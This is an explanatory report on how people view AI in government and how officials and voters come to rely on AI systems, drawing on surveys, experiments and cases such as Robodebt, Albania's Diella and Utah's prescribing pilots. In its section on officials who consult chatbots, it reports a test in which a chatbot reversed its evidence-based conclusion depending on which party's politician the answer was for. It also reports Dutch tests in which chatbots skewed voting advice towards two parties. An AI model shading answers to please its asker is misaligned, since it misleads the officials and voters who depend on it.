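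The comparison also favours the chatbot. People choose their own chatbot and can drop it if it annoys them, and it usually answers politely within seconds. Nearly half the voters in a constituency may have opposed their representative, who also has to raise taxes and turn down requests. People who trust a chatbot "to act in my best interests" may mean only that it gives useful help with a letter to the landlord.

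Over the year, 55% of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Of the people and institutions the project asked about, only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. A company can change how its chatbot answers political questions overnight without users noticing, so people who trust a chatbot but not the company behind it are still relying on that company.

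Participants in the ninth and latest round, 1,103 people in 69 countries, were much more likely to believe in AI's competence than to want it in charge. While 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf when the Collective Intelligence Project asked how they would most like community decisions handled. More people, 8.4%, chose a human deciding for them. The most popular answer, at 49.7%, was an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided.

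So roughly a third of participants thought AI might do a better job than politicians but still did not want to give it the job. The project also asked people to suppose that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans. On that assumption, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. One widely supported reason was that humans are the ones affected by the decisions.

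Many participants did want AI's help. For decisions on local spending, 47.8% preferred assistance from AI and 28.0% preferred it from humans. A larger share, 77.2%, thought they would be more likely to take part if an AI gave them a personal report on what a community decision would mean for their household. Their complaint was more about influence than information, since 48.7% said that one of the main barriers to having a say was that their view would not change anything. Some would also delegate to an AI, with 26.6% willing to let it represent their arguments and 9.5% willing to let it attend a meeting in their place.

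### Do populists want machines to govern?

If anger at a corrupt elite made people want AI to replace politicians, populists should be more willing than others to accept it. König tested this with the German survey. A commercial panel company recruited 1,115 people aged 18 to 74, matching the population by age, sex and region. König removed those who rushed or failed an attention check, leaving 925.

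Most surveys of populism combine a belief in the will of the people with a dislike of politicians, but König measured them separately. His populism questions covered only how democracy should work, for instance whether the quality of a political decision depends on how directly it expresses the true will of the people. Other questions measured disaffection with politicians, trust in institutions and satisfaction with democracy.

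König also measured support for rival ideas of democracy. The most relevant here is what he calls majoritarian relativism. People who hold it think politics should follow the majority's current mood and give people as much as possible of what they want. They do not believe in a single true will of the people. König compares this to a consumer's attitude. Pluralists, by contrast, value debate, compromise and understanding why other people disagree.

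People's ideas of democracy made almost no difference to their answers about using AI in administration or to assist politicians, but they did matter when AI would take over from politicians. A companion paper in German, König (2022), in *Populismus versus majoritärer Relativismus*, gives the figures for accepting AI in politicians' place, where "accepting" means an average score of at least 3 out of 5 on the two strongest uses. The estimates come from a logistic regression, which estimates how much each attitude raises or lowers the odds of acceptance when the other attitudes stay the same. The last column shows what the coefficients imply for a person who starts with a 10% chance of accepting.

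| One point more of | Coefficient | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Populism | −0.45 | 7% |
| Majoritarian relativism | +0.72 | 19% |
| Pluralism | −0.63 | 6% |
| Disaffection with politicians | −0.11 (not statistically significant) | 9% |

Researchers usually measure populism in two parts: belief in a true will of the people, and dislike of politicians. Among Germans, the first went with less acceptance of AI rule, and the second made no clear difference. König's explanation for the first result, much as Caramani's theory would predict, is that a remote system's calculation is not the will of the people. AI rule fits much better with the idea that whatever satisfies the majority is democratic, because on that view it matters little who or what satisfies them.

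However, this finding is about separate attitudes, and people hold several at once. Those who scored high on populism usually scored high on majoritarian relativism too, with a correlation of 0.60. By König's coefficients, someone one point higher on *both* would have about a 13% chance of accepting AI in place of politicians, up from 10%. Only 3% of respondents were above average on populism and below average on both of the other attitudes.

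Once König accounted for other attitudes, majoritarian relativism still predicted support for Alternative for Germany (AfD), the country's right-wing populist party, but belief in a true popular will did not. Some people who are open to machine government may therefore support the party for reasons that have little to do with populism, which matters for anyone who identifies populists by how they vote. The study did not report whether AfD voters as a group were more willing than others to be governed by AI.

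Support for rule by experts had no clear link with support for replacing politicians with AI, although several theorists had thought the two went together. König suggests that people who want experts in charge have human experts in mind. This result is less firm than the one for populism, because he found a weak positive link when he used only some of his questions on expert rule. Germany may also be a poor place to look for a link. In Caramani's nine-country research, 6.5% of Germans belonged to the strongly technocratic group, compared with 19% of Greeks.

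People who think professional politicians should get on with governing without bothering citizens were also more open to AI decisions. Like the majoritarian relativists, they care more about results than about taking part or arguing.

König's evidence is the best available on populist attitudes, but it describes one country at one time, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when most respondents had never talked to a capable AI system. A populist who has since spent years asking a chatbot for advice might see it less as the experts' tool and more as an ally against them. Marcos-Marne and Gil de Zuñiga's *Democracy ex machina and democracy by the people* could show whether this has happened, because it uses repeated surveys of the same people in Chile, Spain and the United States about populism, technocracy and democracy with AI. Their conference abstract describes the method but gives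 no results.

### Social breakdown, left and right

Some people may also support replacing politicians with AI because they feel that society is falling apart. Psychologists call this feeling anomie. People who have it think that shared values are collapsing and that leaders have lost their authority or effectiveness. Dono and Moreno Bella (2024), in *Enter the matrix*, expected these people to favour a government run by AI. They reasoned in *EASP Grant Report* (Moreno-Bella and Dono, 2024) that a machine cannot take bribes, and that a ruler without morals of its own might seem like an advantage in a society that no longer agrees on right and wrong.

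They ran three studies with 754 participants in Spain, the European country where the IE survey had found the most support. People who saw more social breakdown were more supportive of AI government. But temperament could explain this, since a gloomy person might both see more breakdown and say yes to any drastic change. So in the second and third studies, the researchers tried to create a sense of breakdown in some participants and compared them with the rest. Support for AI government did not change.

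Anomie and support are linked, but the experiments give little reason to think that one causes the other. Perhaps a short exercise in an online study is too weak to alter how people see their country. An unplanned analysis did find a small effect of the feeling that leadership had broken down. However, it used a test that looks for an effect in only one direction and is easier to pass than the usual one, so the result justifies little more than another study. The researchers also expected two personality traits, a need for clear-cut answers and a preference for social hierarchy, to strengthen the link, but neither made a significant difference.

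Conservatives in the Spanish studies were consistently more supportive of AI government, but an Israeli study found the opposite. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur et al., 2024) surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis on April 3–5, 2023, during mass protests against the government's plan to weaken the courts. Compared with people on the right, those on the left and in the centre were more favourable to using AI in government decisions, thought it more legitimate and feared it less.

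Gur and colleagues had expected this because people on the left tend to be more open to new things. They also considered that opponents of the government at the time might welcome any limit on its power, even an unfamiliar one. Consistent with this, centrists and left-wingers who felt less able to influence politics supported AI more, though the link was weak. The study measured ideology, not populism, and most of its questions concerned AI as a tool for governing, so it provides little evidence about support for replacing politicians altogether.

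In Britain, Pickering and colleagues found more support on the right for both AI assistance and delegation to AI. In Japan, their figures show no significant link between ideology and support, although parts of their discussion describe one.

These results suggest that whether people's own side is in office may matter more than whether they are on the left or the right. Spain had a Socialist-led government, Britain had elected a Labour one four months before the survey, and Israel had the most right-wing government in its history. In all three, the side out of power was more favourable towards AI. König found no link with ideology in Germany, where the main centre-right and centre-left parties were governing together. None of the researchers designed their studies to test this idea. Japan does not support it, since it had a conservative government but showed no clear difference between left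 and right.

In Japan, people with more trust in the government were more willing to accept both AI assistance and AI decisions. In Britain, they were more willing to accept assistance, but trust made no difference to their views on delegating decisions to AI. This suggests that people don't mainly want AI as an escape from bad politicians, since the least trusting would then have been the keenest. Many respondents seem to have considered whether they trusted the government to use AI properly.

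### AI candidates and parties

Elections are a different test of support for AI politicians, because voting takes more effort than ticking a box in an online survey. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* lists a first wave of AI politicians: Denmark's Leader Lars, New Zealand's SAM, Romania's ION, Russia's Alisa and an "AI Mayor" in Japan. They attracted more attention from the media than from voters. Some never stood for election, such as ION, which the Romanian prime minister presented in 2023 as an adviser that would tell him what citizens thought.

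Several of these projects repeated the complaint that politicians do not listen. SAM's makers promised that, unlike human politicians, it would not forget or ignore what voters told it. The Synthetic Party, led by Leader Lars, wanted to represent Danes who do not vote, and took its programme from the writings of fringe parties. It did not collect enough signatures to run in Denmark's 2022 election.

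In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city of 150,000 people on the edge of Tokyo, promising to let AI make policy impartially. He lost heavily, with about 4,000 votes. The AI Mayor received 516 votes in a 2022 election.

Later candidates did no better, even though voters could by then hold a real conversation with the machine. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as the human representative of "AI Steve", a chatbot that was to gather policies from local people. He received 179 votes. The same summer, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He received 327 votes.

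All of these were tiny campaigns with little money and no established party behind them, and human candidates in that position usually lose badly too. Putting a machine on the ballot has not attracted enough voters to overcome those handicaps, but these results cannot show how a well-funded AI candidate would do.

The one clear success, Team Mirai, is also in Japan, and it uses AI differently. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded the party in 2025, a year after he won about 154,000 votes as an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo. Existential Hope's *Supercooperation* describes how the party works. A citizen tells a chatbot about a problem, and the chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. If enough other citizens support the draft, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's lawmakers may submit to parliament.

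Team Mirai won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote. Some of its voters may have cared more about its other policies, or about having a new party to vote for, than about its use of AI. But half of the participants in the ninth Global Dialogue said they wanted AI to help citizens take part while people make the decisions, and the party offered roughly that. Its members of parliament are human, and voters can remove them at the next election.

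## How official decisions pass from people to machines

Few people want AI to decide for them, but a public office that uses AI for help can start handing decisions to it without announcing the change. An agency usually buys a system to help its staff, who gradually come to depend on it while the law still names them as the decision-makers.

### From sorting cases to signing them

Suppose a city housing office receives 1,000 applications for emergency help each week. Its five officials have about 12 minutes for each application, so the city buys a system to help them. Control could then pass to the system in five steps:

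1. The system sorts the applications by urgency. Officials still make every decision, but families near the bottom of the list may wait for weeks because of a score that nobody checked.
2. The system recommends an answer. Officials now open each file with "approve" or "refuse" already on the screen.
3. The recommendation becomes the default. Accepting it takes one click, while rejecting it takes a written explanation and a manager's approval.
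4. Review shrinks. Officials agree with the system in 97% of cases, so the city decides that one official can do the work of five. That official has less than two and a half minutes for each application.
5. The official only signs.

The 97% agreement rate used to justify the staff cut is weak evidence, because it could mean either that the system is very accurate or that officials had stopped checking its recommendations. To find out which, the city would need some officials to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. If it skips that test, it may give up most of its human review without knowing whether the review was catching mistakes.

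### Why a human in the loop may miss the error

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, an official accepts a wrong answer despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the official misses a problem because the system did not flag it. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, describes both in its report *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, drawing on Medaglia's work on policymaking.

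In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that warned them of problems and some without. When the aid failed to give a warning, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

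These were students in a laboratory, but public officials have additional reasons to go along with a machine. If a system is right 98 times in 100, an official who approves everything will be right just as often, and will work much faster than a careful colleague. Officials also risk more blame for wrongly overruling the system, which counts as a personal mistake, than for accepting a bad recommendation, which counts as following procedure.

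Some research on public decisions is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer tool scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and a fault temporarily made it show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no general tendency for people to follow advice more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

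The Allegheny workers had heard the allegations and could look up the family's records, which gave them grounds for doubting a score that an official who sees only the score would lack. Human review is therefore a real check only if the reviewer has independent information, time to use it and permission to disagree.

### Officials who consult chatbots

A chatbot can influence a decision without scoring any cases. Civil servants ask chatbots to summarise research and suggest proposals, and a minister may later choose among options that a chatbot helped select. The British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down as departments moved to commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot. The Ministry of Justice agreed to give 2,500 civil servants OpenAI's ChatGPT.

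It is hard for outsiders to learn what officials ask chatbots. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, especially Claude, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts his chatbot use as private thinking, but then a minister's main use of AI falls outside the public record.

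The organisation also tested chatbots on requests like those officials might write. In one test, the researchers changed only whether the answer was for a prominent Social Democrat or a prominent Christian Democrat. The chatbot reversed its conclusion about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests were small, and similar changes had no such effect in other cases. But an official who checked every fact in such an answer could still miss the bias, because it may lie in which true facts the chatbot chose and how it weighed them.

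### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic instead of AI, and it deliberately removed human review. The Department of Human Services proposed it to recover supposed overpayments made to welfare recipients since 2010–11, and began a pilot in 2015.

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. When the two did not match, an official used to investigate, asking the employer for pay records if necessary. Officials had handled about 20,000 of these cases a year, but the automated system sent out about 20,000 notices a week. Recipients now had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they could not, or did not reply, the system spread their annual income evenly over every fortnight.

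Consider someone who earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no income:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | $500 | $500 | $13,000 |

The yearly total is correct in both rows, but benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The system would treat this person as having hidden $500 of income in each of 13 fortnights.

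The size of the false debt depended on the benefit rules. In the late 2010s, the first $104 of earnings a fortnight did not reduce the main unemployment payment. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. Earnings of $500 a fortnight would reduce it by $75 plus $147.60, or $222.60. Over 13 fortnights, a person who owed nothing would be billed $2,893.80, and the department often added a 10% recovery fee.

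The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that robodebt's income averaging assumes steady earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, but recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

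The Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the department's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Its report in July 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, repeated those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was released. Holmes heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

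People could appeal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging during the scheme. But each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these lower-level decisions, and the department neither appealed them nor changed its method. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, says the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. That month the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

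Holding individuals responsible took even longer. The commission referred people for possible civil and criminal action in a chapter the public cannot read, and recommended a body with power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. The government settled a class action in 2020, and in 2025 agreed to pay victims a further $475 million. A rejected claimant could at least show that the sum was wrong, since anyone can redo an average with a calculator. Showing that a complex model's risk score was wrong would be much harder.

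In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score and counted non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the system gave them no information about why an application had scored highly. The authority often demanded back a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Parents could appeal to the courts, but until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The software was only one cause of the scandal, since harsh legislation and judges who would not soften it made the false accusations ruinous.

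### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has transferred much less power to AI than it announced. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as a member of his cabinet. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reported that Diella would mainly manage and award all public contracts, making the process "100% free of corruption".

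Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where citizens use public services. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state's information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Five months after the appointment, Shehu (2026) found in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still a chatbot. An IT expert told her there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions on its own. It had addressed parliament from a screen and won an award in Dubai, but had no known record of awarding contracts.

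The government's own account supports this. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the Media and Information Agency, reports a speech in which Rama said that work on building a new purchasing system was ready to start and that Diella was "being prepared" for its role. The agency's summary says that people will still make the decisions. As evidence of cleaner purchasing, Rama said that contracts negotiated directly with a supplier, without a public notice, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4%. Diella can't have caused most of that fall, because the chatbot did not exist until 2025.

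Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that provided for the virtual minister, Diella. The court refused on October 8, 2026. *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports the court's view that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability.

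The full reasons followed on November 9. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a tool for processing data in public purchasing. They reasoned that it is neither a legal person nor a ministry, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The contested provisions had legal effect only on the prime minister and created no new powers, so the court could not review them as it would a law. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

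The ruling leaves Rama and the officials who sign contracts responsible for them. A company that loses a tender can still complain to Albania's Public Procurement Commission and then go to court. But Rama said that Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the setting of price limits and the evaluation of bids. If that happens, the system will have narrowed the choice of bidders before any official picks a winner, as in the housing office.

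Removing officials from the evaluation would leave other opportunities for corruption, because the people who train a chatbot, choose its suppliers and enter its data can still take bribes. In December 2025 a special court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest or other restrictions while prosecutors investigated suspected corruption in the agency's own contracts. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the investigation brought new scrutiny to the plan to use Diella against corruption.

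### AI in lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. Under the plan, an AI system would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects, and suggest changes. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said it could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. In June he announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies.

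The 70% figure was a forecast, and an advisory seat does not carry the power to make law. The constitution still requires the country's rulers to approve federal laws and the president to sign them. It is therefore formally clear who is responsible, but citizens cannot vote those people out. Only citizens on a restricted list can vote, and they elect only half of the Federal National Council, which can discuss bills and propose changes but cannot block them. A party to a court case can question whether a law is constitutional, but that does not show whether ministers debated the system's draft or simply accepted it. Few other people are in a position to ask, because the country has no independent legislature.

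### AI and federal regulations in the United States

The Trump administration has used AI both to find regulations to abolish and to write new ones. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Musk had led. DOGE estimated in a presentation that the government could abolish about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal rules because the law no longer required them. The tool had assessed 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. A housing department employee said the tool had made several errors, including misreading the law. The White House said it had not approved any single plan.

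In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A demonstration for staff had suggested that AI could do 80 to 90% of the writing. According to meeting notes, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said the department did not need perfect rules and wanted "good enough" ones. It had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was not yet public. Some employees worried about errors in rules that keep aircraft and pipelines safe.

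The evidence is weak for the widely repeated claim that the US administration took its formula for the April 2025 tariffs from a chatbot. Observers noticed that the formula resembled the answer several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits, but AlgorithmWatch calls the link "admittedly unprovable". The formula divides the US trade deficit with each country by that country's exports to the United States, which is simple enough for officials to have devised themselves.

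The law is clearer for regulations. The head of an agency answers for a rule no matter who or what drafted it. Normally the agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. People harmed by the final rule can sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency did not give adequate reasons. These requirements generally also apply when an agency abolishes a rule.

The value of public comments on proposed rules depends on someone reading the text closely. If AI lets agencies produce proposals much faster, the affected companies, charities and local governments will have less time to read each one. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful without inviting comments, wherever an exception in the law allowed it. Using that exception would remove the stage at which an outsider is most likely to notice an error in a machine's interpretation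 of a statute.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit in Utah

Utah has given AI legal authority to act in individual cases, within narrow limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can adjust how a rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the field. The state also says that such an agreement does not endorse the technology.

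The first such agreement on prescriptions, in January 2026, allowed an AI from the company Doctronic to renew common medicines for $4 each. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore, says that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI renews prescriptions by itself, and reviewers look at a random sample of about 10%. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, which a different part of the state government was running. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the pilot the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

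On October 5, 2026, a second pilot went further by letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review described the terms that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

| Stage | What the physician does | Who decides in practice |
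|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | The physician, with AI assistance |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | The AI, with a full check later |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The AI |

Unlike the housing office, Utah set out these steps in advance and tied them to a number of cases, but the numbers are small. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 500 prescriptions without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritation or delay, but it would be a poor basis for approving an AI to start people on blood thinners.

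Utah's agreements can require a company to compensate users and pay fines, and can give it time to correct a fault before it faces a penalty, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. This makes responsibility easier to trace than when an official approves a recommendation from a system the agency bought. A patient whom the AI turns down needs no formal appeal because a human doctor can still consider the case, but welfare claimants have no such alternative when the only office that can pay them refuses.

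### Where automation helped

During the pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor rural families but had no up-to-date register of who was poor. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues surveyed a sample of people about what they consumed, then trained a model to estimate consumption from patterns of mobile phone use. The government used the model's estimates to decide which of the people who applied by phone would get money.

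The researchers reported in *Nature* in 2022 that the model wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the government's other option, which was to choose recipients by where they lived or what work they did. They estimated that the model wrongly left out 9% to 35% more people than a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register, and building one would have taken too long for families who were already hungry.

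The government remained responsible for the payments, but rejected applicants had little basis for challenging a decision. They could not easily show that their pattern of calls and text messages made them look richer than they were, whereas a worker can correct a wrong payslip. Applicants also needed access to a phone, so the poorest people could miss out without ever being assessed.

Michigan automated a simpler decision, whether to clear an old conviction from someone's record. People could already ask a court to do this, but the process took time and money. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in 2020 that only 6.5% of those who qualified had succeeded within five years. In April 2023 the state began clearing many eligible records automatically, which it says has helped more than a million people. The computer applies a published rule to the state's records, much as Robodebt's did to tax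 data, but Michigan's rule is lawful and a match benefits the person. Anyone whose record the system misses can still apply to a judge.

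## How people come to rely on chatbots for their own judgement

An official who follows a machine's recommendation leaves a record, and someone can later ask who decided. Private reliance on chatbots leaves much less evidence. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate doesn't have to tell anyone, and may later forget where the opinion came from. So researchers have to work from surveys, experiments and the conversation records that AI companies keep.

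### Four kinds of reliance

"Relying on AI" can mean four things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another. The table uses the example of a voter preparing for a local referendum on rent control.

| Kind of reliance | What the voter does | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | Asks which cities have tried rent control | Surveys of chatbot use, and tests of knowledge before and after |
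| Cognitive offloading | Has the chatbot summarise both campaigns' leaflets, then weighs the arguments | Records of which tasks people hand over and what they do with the result |
| Accepting an answer without checking | Asks how to vote, and votes that way | Experiments in which the AI is secretly wrong |
| Persuasion | Debates the issue with a chatbot and comes round to its side | Opinion ratings, compared with those of people who had no such conversation |

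Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the third kind "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. People who offload a task, by contrast, keep reasoning and use the tool for part of the work. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for chatbot users, uses the same distinction. Researchers can't observe scrutiny directly, so they infer it from behaviour, such as whether someone repeats the AI's wrong answer.

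### Political questions

The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after Britain's general election of July 4, 2024. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) report in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks.

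The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes this as information "directly relevant to their electoral choice", but the question covered any British political issue or current affairs, so someone who had asked about a rail strike also counted. When the survey asked which sources people had used to find out about politics, only 9% picked chatbots, compared with 54% for television.

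Eighty-seven percent of those who had used chatbots for political information found them accurate. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were accurate, since someone who believed a confidently worded wrong answer would also have called it accurate.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) is a more recent survey of 1,000 US adults, conducted on March 6–16, 2026. About 44% had used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, most often to check something they had seen or heard, or to learn about a current issue. Fewer, 37%, were comfortable using one to help choose a candidate in the midterms, and only 11% were very comfortable. Among people aged 30 to 49, 48% were comfortable doing so, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over. In the older group, 65% never used chatbots for politics, compared with 47% of the younger group.

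In the Netherlands, de León, Votta and colleagues asked 1,220 citizens before the 2025 parliamentary election how likely they were to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten said they were likely to, and the share fell steeply with age:

| Age | Likely | Might | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

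They estimated that 1.8 million Dutch citizens could be asking chatbots for such advice. That is a tenth of the population, including children, and a tenth of the electorate would be closer to 1.3 million. Respondents were also predicting what they would do, and some of those who said "likely" probably never asked. But some people may have been too embarrassed to admit they would ask.

Several chatbots gave poor voting advice when the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested them. They picked either the right-wing PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA as the best match in more than 56% of cases, and for one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Some other parties hardly ever appeared, even when the authority entered positions that matched theirs perfectly.

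Chatbots helped people learn facts about as well as search engines did in the British institute's first experiment. The 1,147 participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine, and rated the statements again. Research made both groups believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by about the same amount. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than the search engine users.

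Luettgau and colleagues estimated the effect of researching a topic at 0.26 on their statistical scale, and the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02. They had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. But plausible values for the difference ranged from −0.09 to 0.13, so the experiment rules out a large difference between the tools but not a small one. Research also made people's opinions more progressive, equally with both tools, which makes it hard to attribute the shift to political bias in the chatbots.

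These participants had a research task and knew that questions would follow, so they may have been more careful than someone who casually asks a chatbot about immigration. The institute tested only a few models in short sessions, mostly without the web access that chatbots now commonly have.

### Experiments with wrong answers

Shaw and Nave studied what people do when a chatbot is wrong, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

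In the first experiment, 359 people each tried to solve seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the questionnaire. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
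| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer about 80% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone.

The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, having it available lowered accuracy by 14 points. People consulted it on 53% of those puzzles, so if it affected only the puzzles on which they consulted it, each consultation lowered their chance of a right answer by about 27 points. In most of the other cases where people followed the wrong answer, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

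The same problem affects how Shaw and Nave separate surrender from offloading. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73% of these cases across the three experiments) and overruling it with the right answer as offloading (20%). In the remaining 7%, people overruled the AI but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who worked hard on a puzzle, fell for the tempting answer and then saw the chatbot agree would therefore count as having surrendered.

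Payment and feedback made participants less likely to follow the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who got neither money nor feedback. They still followed the AI more often than not when it was wrong. In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered accuracy with and without AI. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

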